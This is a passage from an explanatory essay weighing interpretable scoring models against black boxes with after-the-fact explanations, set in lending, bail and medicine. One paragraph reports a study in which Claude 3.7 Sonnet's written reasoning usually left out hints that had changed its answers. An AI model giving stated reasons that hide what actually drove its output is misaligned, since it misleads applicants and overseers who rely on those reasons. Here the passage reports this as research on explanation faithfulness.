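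Whole-number weights are convenient for the user but make the best table hard to find. Ordinary logistic regression can adjust its weights a little at a time until the fit stops improving. RiskSLIM has to choose among combinations of whole numbers, and with 21 possible weights for each of ten characteristics, there are about 17 trillion combinations. Rounding the weights from a logistic regression is quicker but often loses accuracy. For example, three weights of 0.4 would round to zero, although together they add more than a full point. RiskSLIM uses mathematical bounds to rule out large groups of combinations, and can find the best table, or nearly the best, within minutes if the number of characteristics is moderate.

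In a lecture, Rudin presents a table that hospitals use to decide how long to monitor the brain activity of critically ill patients. Seizures can damage the brain, but continuous monitoring is expensive. The table, called 2HELPS2B, uses a recording of the brain's electrical activity and one fact from the patient's history:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Epileptiform discharges (spikes typical of epilepsy) | 1 |
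| Any of three named wave patterns (LPD, LRDA or BIPD) | 1 |
| A pattern with fast or sharp activity on top of it | 1 |
| A pattern faster than two cycles a second | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |

A total of 0 means a seizure risk below 5 percent. The risk then rises to 11.9 percent for 1 point, 26.9 for 2, 50.0 for 3, 73.1 for 4, 88.1 for 5 and 95.3 for 6 or more. These figures follow the formula

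risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points))

so each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. A patient with epileptiform discharges and an earlier seizure has 2 points and a risk of 26.9 percent. A doctor who knows something relevant that isn't in the table can raise or lower that estimate.

Rudin reports that monitoring time per patient fell by 63.6 percent and that hospitals could monitor 2.8 times as many patients. This is good evidence that doctors will use such a table, though the figures measure efficiency, not whether fewer patients suffered brain damage.

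### Fitted curves and the asthma rule

A points table treats everyone within a range alike. A generalized additive model can follow gradual changes, because it replaces each fixed weight in a logistic regression with a curve:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

Each *f* is a curve showing how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Rudin thinks the risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off, which a curve can represent but a single weight cannot.

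An explainable boosting machine is a modern version of this model. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues explain in *GAM(e) Changer or Not* (2022) that it builds the curves from many small decision trees, which can follow sharp bends that older methods smooth over. The program first fits one curve per input, then adds the few pairs of inputs whose combined effects most reduce the remaining error. A reader can inspect each pair's effect as a colored map.

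The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisits a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

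Another method in the project produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked doctors about the rule, and they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk.

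The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by removing asthma from the data, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression for the next stage, despite its lower accuracy, because they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with ten pairwise interactions to data on 14,199 patients from the original project. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern was visible in one of the model's graphs, which an expert could delete or redraw. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too received early or intensive care. The first team had missed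 those two problems, although it also had readable models. Someone with the right knowledge still has to examine a readable model, and may miss a false pattern that sounds plausible.

The model was right about the past. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unedited version would suit a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the usual care. Removing the asthma pattern would probably make the model look less accurate on the old records, so testing it on those records could not have revealed the danger. Bail data may be misleading in a similar way. If judges release some defendants only under close supervision, those defendants may look safer than they would be without it.

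Readers can also mistake a readable pattern for a cause. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026), which presents a new method for structured data, warns of this and adds that such tools may give people too much confidence in automated decisions.

### Two proposals and the burden of proof

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She also makes a weaker proposal, which would require organizations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She admits that the ban could discourage companies from useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly.

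Under the ban, the seller would have to prove that no interpretable model performs equally well, which is hard. CORELS can prove that no rule list does better on a given set of past cases, but a points table or additive model might still do better. Regulators would also have to define "equally well". If a black box has an AUC of 0.74 and a points table has 0.735, the difference could be due to chance, or it could mean many more correct decisions in a large population. A more practical rule would let a challenger produce a readable model and then require the seller to show that the black box is clearly better.

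The reporting rule doesn't require a seller to prove that no interpretable model is as accurate as its own, but it relies on the seller to test interpretable models fairly. Rudin complains that researchers often tune their own methods carefully and rival ones poorly. She expects the threat of criticism to keep sellers honest, but critics need the data to check a seller's results. Angelino and colleagues had the COMPAS data only because ProPublica had published it.

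In criminal cases, Garrett and Rudin would have courts presume that any model must be one that lawyers, judges and jurors can fully understand. The government would need strong evidence to justify an exception. New York's highest court has done roughly the opposite with software that analyzes mixed DNA samples, by requiring the defense to show a particular need before it can see the code. Garrett and Rudin cite another DNA program, whose code a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose. Doubts about its accuracy emerged, and the city stopped using it. The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* (2025) describes their call for national and local rules to secure a right to interpretable models.

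The GDPR, the AI Act, ECOA and the new Colorado and California laws contain neither of Rudin's proposals. The nearest equivalent may be the disparate-impact doctrine that the CFPB removed from Regulation B in July 2026. Applying it meant checking whether a lender could have met its needs by a method with less unequal results, much as applying Rudin's ban would mean checking whether it could have used a more interpretable one.

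Idaho has gone furthest in restricting secrecy. Its law on pretrial risk tools, in force since July 2019, was the first of its kind in any state, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). The law, as given in Counsel Stack's *Idaho Code § 19-1910*, opens all the data and records behind a tool to public inspection and testing, and lets defendants review how their own scores were calculated. Builders cannot withhold this information by claiming it is a trade secret. But the law does not require a comparison with simpler models, and a tool could comply even if it were too complicated to understand. The bill's sponsor writes in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that his original version would also have required proof that a tool was free of bias before anyone used it.

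### Who pays for a readable model

Interpretable models can cost more to build. The analyst must solve a harder mathematical problem and learn enough about the field to decide which inputs and rules make sense. A doctor who worked with Rudin's team spent months trying to build a points table by hand before RiskSLIM helped him finish it. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions, the harm from a flawed model outweighs the expense of the analyst's time. That is a good argument for society as a whole, but the company bears the expense, while the harm may fall on someone else, such as a prisoner.

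Companies also have a reason to prefer secrecy. A seller can charge for every COMPAS score, but nobody would pay for each use of three published rules. Rudin suggests that governments or charitable foundations could instead pay developers a lump sum and release the model to the public. The drawbacks of interpretable models may also seem greater than they are because few people have tried to build one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, states that most users of machine learning never attempt an interpretable model. CORELS and explainable boosting machines are now available for free.

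Some defenders of secrecy, including the Dutch government in the SyRI case, fear that people will manipulate a published model. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement. If an applicant like Dana pays off debts to gain points, she also becomes a safer borrower. Rudin's answer works less well for facts that applicants report themselves and nobody checks.

### What counts as interpretable

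A law that favored interpretable models would have to define them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued that researchers use "interpretable" to mean several different things. It can mean that a person can work through the whole model at once, or only that they can understand each part separately. He pointed out that a linear model with thousands of inputs may be no easier to follow than a compact neural network.

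Models that a company could call interpretable differ in how much of them a person can follow. Anyone can work through the three rules for Broward County in a few seconds. In the same 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues built an additive model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms. Each graph is readable, but no doctor could take in all of them, so they propose showing the terms that matter most for each patient. The method from October 2026 is even further from the simple rules, because it computes a new linear formula for every person, and the contributions it shows do not explain how it arrived at that formula.

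Rudin defines an interpretable model broadly, to suit different fields. Its form must be limited in a way that makes it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know. That is sensible guidance for a researcher, but a company's lawyer could argue that almost any model is "useful to someone". Her more recent description, a model small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, is easier to enforce, though it would exclude the readmissions model.

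Lawmakers could instead set a practical test for each kind of decision. For bail, they might require that a defense lawyer with the client's record be able to recalculate the score by hand. The PSA and the three rules would both pass this test. Rudin's reporting proposal requires even less agreement on a definition of interpretability, since a regulator could list the methods that sellers must try.

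## The case for complex models with explanations added afterwards

Many lenders, software vendors and researchers think Rudin demands too much. They would let a lender keep its most accurate model, however complicated, and use a second program to tell each refused applicant why. European and American law both allow this if the reasons are true. The reasons given for a single decision can be true, but some common methods also produce false or misleading ones, and an applicant usually can't tell which kind they have received.

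### What the defenders want to protect

The first argument for this approach is accuracy. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that popular explanation methods work with any model, so a developer can explain a model without simplifying it. Explanations can also help developers find faults. One research team noticed that its neural network was reading the word "portable" on X-ray images, which referred to the type of machine, not the patient's illness. Rudin accepts that either an after-the-fact explanation or an interpretable model would have exposed this.

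Companies also want to protect their investment in data and years of work. Explaining individual decisions lets them keep the formula secret. Rudin objects that secrecy also protects bad work. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a secret air-quality model from the company BreezoMeter. The model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities while several other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong. A free government index would have given a reliable answer.

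The third worry is that people will game a transparent model. Suppose Dana's second lender announced that payday-loan repayments in an applicant's bank history raise the risk score. Applicants could make those repayments from another account and look safer without being safer. Rudin answers that a well-designed score rewards real improvement. That is a reasonable standard for a short points table, but it is harder to meet with 400 inputs, many of which only correlate with default. It is harder still in fraud detection, where the targets are trying to evade the model.

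The Dutch data protection authority takes a middle position in draft guidance from April 2026. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals*, an organization may limit an explanation if it can show a concrete risk of manipulation or a genuine intellectual property interest. It must still explain as much as it can and tell the person that it has withheld information and why.

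Secrecy also conflicts with honest explanation. If a lender tells thousands of refused applicants exactly what would have got them a loan, anyone who collects those explanations can work out much of the lender's formula. A lender that wants to keep its formula secret therefore has a reason to keep its explanations vague.

Banks may favor complex models less than this debate suggests. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) cites research in which banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough, and used explanations mainly to improve their models rather than to inform customers.

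### Shapley values for a refused loan

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is among the most widely used methods of feature attribution. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between one applicant's score and the average score.

Suppose Dana applies to a third lender, whose model uses only two facts about her. It predicts these chances of default:

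| | No payday loan in the past year | Payday loan in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| **Low debt** | 4% | 20% |
| **High debt** | 12% | 48% |

Dana has high debt and took a payday loan, so her score is 48 percent. The lender refuses anyone above 20 percent. Of its last 100 applicants, 70 had neither problem, 5 had only high debt, 5 had only a payday loan, and 20 had both. Their average score was 14 percent, so the method divides the 34-point difference between Dana's high debt and her payday loan.

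The program works out what it would predict if it knew only some of the facts:

1. If it knows nothing about Dana, it predicts the average, 14 percent.
2. If it knows only her high debt, it fills in the other fact from the past applicants, a quarter of whom had taken a payday loan. This gives 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 48 = 21 percent.
3. If it knows only about the payday loan, it fills in the debt in the same way, which gives 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 48 = 27 percent.
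4. If it knows both facts, it predicts 48 percent.

Learning about the debt adds 7 points if it comes first (from 14 to 21) and 21 if it comes second (from 27 to 48). The debt's Shapley value is the average of these, 14 points. The payday loan adds 13 points if it comes first and 27 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 20. The two Shapley values add up to the total increase of 34 points. The order matters because the debt and the loan together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

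For a model with *n* inputs, the value of input *j* is

Φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(S) is the average prediction when the program knows only the inputs in S. The fraction gives every order equal weight. A model with 400 inputs has about 10¹²⁰ such sets, so programs either exploit the structure of the model or estimate the values from a sample.

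### How the numbers become reasons

A lender can write an adverse action notice by listing, in plain words, the few contributions that raised the risk most, largest first. Dana's notice would give the payday loan as the first reason and her debt as the second.

A different comparison group would change the reasons. For points-based scores, the official commentary on Regulation B accepts comparing an applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just qualified. At this lender, everyone who only just qualifies has low debt and a payday loan, with a score of 20 percent. Dana differs from them only in her debt, so her debt now accounts for all 28 points between her score and theirs, and the payday loan for none. The first calculation explains why Dana is riskier than average, and the second what separated her from an approval. Both describe the model correctly, so a lender could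 honestly choose whichever reason it preferred to give.

A different way of filling in missing facts can produce a false reason. Suppose the model doesn't use debt and predicts 48 percent for anyone with a payday loan and 8 percent for everyone else, for an average of 18. The method above correctly gives the debt a value of zero. But another common version of SHAP fills in the missing facts from past applicants who share the known ones. Of the 25 past applicants with high debt, 20 had taken a payday loan, so when only Dana's debt is known, the prediction is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 48 = 40 percent. The debt now adds 22 points if it comes first and none if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 11.

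A notice based on those numbers would list debt as the second reason for a refusal, even though debt played no part in the decision. The number accurately describes how risk correlates with debt among the applicants, but a lender that used it in a notice would break its duty to state the factors it actually considered.

### LIME and the choice of neighbors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced another popular method, LIME, in 2016. It makes many altered copies of one applicant's record and runs the black box on each. Then it fits a short weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum serve as the explanation of the black box's output for that applicant.

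Two yes-or-no facts allow only four possible records. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum gives 18 points to Dana's debt and 26 to her payday loan, but it puts her score at 43 percent, while the model put it at 48. If the program leaves out the record least like hers, which has neither problem, the weights become 28 and 36. The formula then matches Dana's score exactly but predicts a −16 percent chance of default for an applicant with neither problem.

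The user has to decide how similar a copy must be to count, and the method doesn't determine the right answer. For larger models, LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs can give the same person different reasons.

### Counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual explanation of the kind that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed, a program searches for the change *δ* to the applicant's data *x* that makes this quantity as small as possible, in the version that Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) give in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*:

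ℓ(*h*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) + *λ* × *θ*(*δ*)

Here *h* is the model and *y* is the decision the applicant wants. The first term penalizes failing to reach that decision, *θ* penalizes the change, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

Dana could get the loan by making either of two changes. Low debt would lower her score to 20 percent, and a year without a payday loan would lower it to 12 percent. The program recommends whichever change its formula rates as smaller. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person. The lender does not know whether Dana could more easily repay $1,500 or go without payday loans for a year, though it could tell her about both options.

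Unlike LIME, a counterfactual explanation need not approximate the model, and the lender can confirm it by rerunning the model once. It can also be useful when the person cannot make the change it describes. The Dutch draft describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender's system had automatically refused him, and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

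Finding the smallest change is much harder than checking one. Artelt and colleagues reviewed the known results and found that the problem is NP-hard for most single models and for combinations of models, such as the thousands of small trees at Dana's second lender. No efficient method can therefore solve every case unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect. Decision trees are exceptions, and so are models in which raising an input always pushes the result in the same direction. Artelt and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, even getting close to the smallest change is hard.

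These proofs concern the worst cases, and practical programs do find changes that work. But the programs usually cannot guarantee that no smaller change would work, so a lender might tell an applicant to pay off $5,000 when $1,500 would have been enough. The statement "you would have got the loan if you had owed $5,000 less" would still be true.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong." If an explanation matched everything the black box computes, the lender could use the explanation instead. An explanation that matches the black box for 90 percent of applicants is wrong for the other 10 percent. Even one that matched every prediction could be unfaithful, because it might use different inputs. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends."

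This is a strong argument against a simple formula that claims to describe the whole model, but it does not apply to every explanation of a single decision. "You would have got the loan with low debt" can be completely true without replacing the model, because it describes only two of the model's results. Rudin acknowledges something similar about rule-based models, which can be large and still give each person a short explanation. So the dilemma does not logically rule out short, true explanations of single decisions, and a lender could give Dana one.

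It is less certain what she could do with that reason. Günther and colleagues study how far an explanation narrows down what the model might be. They take all the models of a given kind that would give Dana her score, then keep only those that would also give her the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the first, using a standard measure of complexity based on how well a set of functions can fit random noise. SHAP fails this test for decision trees with no limit on size, and counterfactuals fail it for the very broad class of smooth functions. Both pass when the models are simple enough, such as shallow trees.

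The researchers conclude that for black boxes these methods "do not provide any tangible information whatsoever about the decision function." That is too strong if it means Dana has learned nothing, since she knows how the model would treat one altered application. But she cannot be sure how the model would treat any other application, and people seldom reapply with exactly one number changed.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank truthfully tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She saves $5,000 a year, gets a raise to $55,000 and applies again at 34 with $14,000. She assumes that a higher income cannot hurt her application and that being two years older will make no difference.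 With a complicated model, either assumption may be false, and the bank could refuse her again.

Their remedy is a card that states how far the advice holds. They made one for a model trained on German credit records, which had told an applicant to open a savings account and put in 100 marks. According to the card, any larger sum would also work, provided the applicant does not open a checking account. A new job or another dependent, however, might change the result. The card would be far more useful than the counterfactual alone. But the model was a single decision tree, and working out such limits for thousands of trees combined would be much harder.

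The 2025 paper also makes the general conjecture that if a model allows useful explanations of this kind for everyone, it must already be simple. A first version has been proved. The conjecture is similar to Rudin's dilemma but harder for defenders of complex models to answer, because it applies to explanations of single decisions.

### When methods disagree

Günther and colleagues cite research, including a 2022 study by Krishna and others, showing that different explanation methods tend to give widely different results. The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Dana's debt, for example, was worth 14, 18 or 28 points, depending on the method and the comparison. The lender still has to choose one list of reasons to send Dana, and she sees only that list.

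A single explanation method can also give inconsistent results. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) warn in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals* that small, realistic changes in a person's data can greatly shift the importance SHAP gives to each input. Two nearly identical applicants might then get different reasons for the same refusal.

The best evidence for explaining complex models afterwards comes from lending. In 2022, FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford published tests of several companies' explanation tools on credit models. Some tools reliably identified inputs that mattered to a refusal, but results varied and no tool was best for every purpose. This supports FinRegLab's later advice that lenders should validate a technique in the setting where they use it. It also means that a lender who says only that it used a standard method has a poor defense.

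In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties that the AI Act's explanation duties seem to require. These are some of the scores:

| Property | SHAP | LIME | DiCE (counterfactuals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only inputs that influenced the result | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Leaves out no input that did | 5 | 2 | 3 |
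| Covers the model's full reasoning | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Gives similar people similar explanations | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Sovrano and colleagues produced the scores by revising a first draft from ChatGPT in light of published research, and they warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance. SHAP's 5s apply to exact calculations, but programs often use approximations. If even an exact calculation fills in missing facts from similar applicants, it can credit an input that the model never used, as Dana's debt showed. The 4 for similar explanations is also hard to reconcile with what Käsbohrer and colleagues report.

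Researchers seldom define what an explanation is supposed to achieve. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77 percent proposed a new method and only 11 percent formally defined the goal.

### Whether such explanations satisfy the legal right

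Legal scholars are doubtful too. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that the academic literature meant to connect law with explanation methods mostly fails to do so. The Dutch draft cites a study that found that no available technique explains a decision fully enough for the person affected to check it. For the most opaque models, the authority thinks no technique is good enough yet. It wants organizations to establish whether they can explain such a model's decisions at all before they adopt it. If the final guidance keeps this rule, it could push Dutch lenders toward simpler models without formally requiring them.

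Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" when they formally comply with the law but give the applicant nothing to act on. He compares the bank to a judge who relies on an expert witness. The judge cannot justify a ruling by writing that the expert decided the case, and nobody expects the judge to record which neurons fired. A bank should likewise set out the facts and the relevant legal and contractual terms, and explain why they justify the refusal.

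Dana would probably find such a letter easier to understand and dispute than a list of SHAP values. But a bank could write a persuasive letter about her debts even if the model had never used them. The European Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", so a justification could supplement a faithful explanation but not replace it.

A faithful explanation may also fail to show that a decision was mistaken. Wachter and her coauthors thought counterfactuals "could be helpful for contesting decisions" (quoted in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, 2026). Freiesleben, Meding and König are less hopeful in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026). An explanation might suggest that an applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. That makes no sense, so the model is probably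 wrong about someone with similar data, but it may still be right about her.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should make a lender reverse its decision by its own standards: that equally good models disagree about the applicant, that her data are wrong and the correct data would have got her the loan, or that the lender overlooked a fact that would change the result. Glenn Rodríguez had only part of the second kind, because he had evidence that one of his COMPAS answers was wrong but not that correcting it would have changed the result.

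They deliberately leave aside objections to the lender's standards. A counterfactual can strongly support such an objection. The Finnish applicant could object to any system that would have approved him had he been a woman, without having to show that the lender had misjudged his risk.

### Reading the network, or asking it

Some researchers hope to explain neural networks by examining their parts directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that most individual neurons are understandable, contrary to the standard view that they mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that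 a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

This approach studies the model's actual computation rather than an approximation of it, so it could in principle give faithful reasons. But even if we knew what each neuron does, explaining why a hiring model gave a résumé a low score would still require someone to trace which of a great many neurons mattered and condense the result into a few sentences, and that summary could again be wrong. The approach would also do little for lenders whose black boxes are made of decision trees, which have no neurons.

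Asking a language model why it gave a score is easier, and it will produce a fluent answer. Such an answer does not count as an explanation under the Dutch draft, because the model cannot examine its own parameters or training. For example, if a model outputs that the square root of 9 is 3 because 3 times 3 is 9, this reasoning supports the answer but is no evidence of how the model reached it.

Experiments support this caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an employer would need to test the model it uses. Otherwise, a rejected applicant could receive a plausible explanation about missing skills when something else in the résumé had lowered the score.

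The quality of a model's stated reasons may also depend on who receives them. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models justify their decisions about different demographic groups, and warns that organizations could face legal trouble if their models write shorter or more negative explanations for minorities. Its method needs no access to the model, so it is practical for outside auditors, but it cannot show whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

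### A test that could settle the dispute

A company can also deliberately build a model whose explanations look harmless while its decisions are biased. A convincing test would therefore need an independent tester with full access to the model.

The tester could draw 1,000 refused applicants at random and write down what each explanation implies before running the model again. If a notice lists debt as a principal reason, lowering the debt should noticeably lower the risk score. If a change described in a counterfactual is supposed to lead to approval, the model should approve the altered application, and should still approve it when the applicant is two years older and earns slightly more. The tester should repeat the test with reasons picked at random from the lender's usual list, because even a random reason will sometimes be right in a model with many inputs.

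In a second part, the tester would build the black boxes and so know the right answers in advance. Some of these models would not use an input that is closely correlated with one they do use, as in the example of Dana's debt. An explanation method that often named the unused input would be unfit for adverse action notices.

If Rudin is right, a substantial share of the explanations would fail. If nearly all of them passed, including those for slightly changed applicants, her objection about faithfulness would be much weaker for that model and method, though her points about secrecy and undetected errors in the data would still apply. If many failed, lenders who rely on such methods would be sending false reasons to people who have no way to know they are false.

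Both sides would first have to agree on what an explanation claims. "Debt contributed 14 points" can be tested only if the lender also states the comparison group and how the program filled in the missing facts. Lenders would also have to give the tester access to their models because, as Günther and colleagues note, explanations are hard to audit after the fact.

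## The case for judging models by tested results

A decision can be bad even when its explanation is true, so some researchers would test the decisions themselves. They think people are owed accurate and fair decisions, and that a regulator can establish both qualities by measuring how often a model errs and about whom, even if nobody understands how it works. Their best-known evidence is a study of bail in New York City. That study also shows that such testing is difficult, because nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

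### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used examples from medicine to argue that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing is a better reason to trust a model than an explanation is. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Plausible theories, on the other hand, have hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because a less accurate model can lead to missed diagnoses.

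London wants regulators to limit each model to the task for which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for a particular disease. Developers would test it on several populations, compare it with current practice in a trial that measured patients' health, and keep checking it afterward. Neither ECOA nor New York City's hiring law requires anything close to this.

He also reads Caruana's asthma case differently, arguing that the error would have been to use the pneumonia model for a new task, deciding who needed a hospital bed, without testing it for that task. He is right, but the doctors could have discovered the danger through such a test only by sending some patients with asthma home. They instead spotted it in a readable rule.

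Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021. A heat map can show which part of a chest X-ray most affected a model's diagnosis, but that part may contain both a sign of pneumonia and the edge of the heart, and the doctor can't tell which one mattered. People tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation over explanations for individual patients, though they think explanations can help developers find faults. Their argument is against explaining black boxes afterward, so it does not apply to a six-line points table like 2HELPS2B.

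The comparison with drugs is weaker outside medicine, because a doctor and a patient usually want the same result, while a lender can profit from a model that treats some applicants badly. Even within medicine, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, found a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

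### Are judges any easier to read?

John Zerilli and three coauthors argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge can always give reasons, but those reasons may not have produced the decision. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton in which simple decision trees that used only a few facts accurately reproduced British bail decisions, so a judge who cites many considerations may be following only two or three.

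The philosopher Scott Hill lays out the argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. The argument assumes that opaque models are at least as transparent as people, and that if so, nobody should demand more transparency from them. Hill answers that people also worry about models because they are opaque in a different way from humans. We know roughly how a tired or prejudiced judge goes wrong, but few people would have guessed that a neural network was reading the word "portable" on X-rays. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a stricter standard for algorithms in two kinds of situations.

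Another reason to hold models to a stricter standard than judges is that a flaw in a statewide score affects every defendant in the state, while one judge's odd habit affects only the people in one courtroom. If judges' reasoning is hard to understand, that could equally be a reason to demand more of them.

The double-standard argument is more persuasive when the model also predicts better than the person it would replace. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment, in which untrained people predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm. They got the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on the three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right, and judges seldom get such prompt feedback. However, the participants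 were not judges, who have experience and see the defendant in person.

### Five years of New York City arrests

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges, using records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose cases required a bail decision. Judges released nearly three-quarters of them. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the main outcome was a missed court date, which the study groups under "crime" for short.

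The researchers trained a black box, made of many small decision trees, on defendants whom judges had released. It used each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race or sex. They then ran it on cases they had not used to train it. Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released missed court.

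This shows that judges released some very risky people, but not that the algorithm would have done better overall, because nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. A judge may have jailed a man because he was drunk and threatening at the hearing, which isn't in the records. If the algorithm bases its prediction for him on released men with the same record, it will underestimate his risk.

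The researchers partly avoided this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants because cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss court. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 and would jail the 10 with the highest predicted risk. The remaining 80 were all actually released, so the researchers can count how many missed court without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. If only 9 did, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

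This method can test only decisions to jail more people than the lenient judge did. The researchers also estimated what would happen if the algorithm ranked everybody, including people whom every judge would have jailed. To do this, they had to predict those people's behavior from that of similar people who were released. In that simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

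The size of these gains depends on the prediction about jailed defendants, but other evidence also supports the finding that judges make avoidable mistakes. Courthouse News reports that a later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting pretrial misconduct.

### Two facts instead of sixty-four

The bail study showed that a black box could outperform judges, but it did not try a model that judges could read. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, did so with 165,000 cases of nonviolent offenses from a large city's prosecutor. Their method selects a few facts, fits a logistic regression, and rescales and rounds the weights. It produced this table for the risk of missing court:

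| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or older | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

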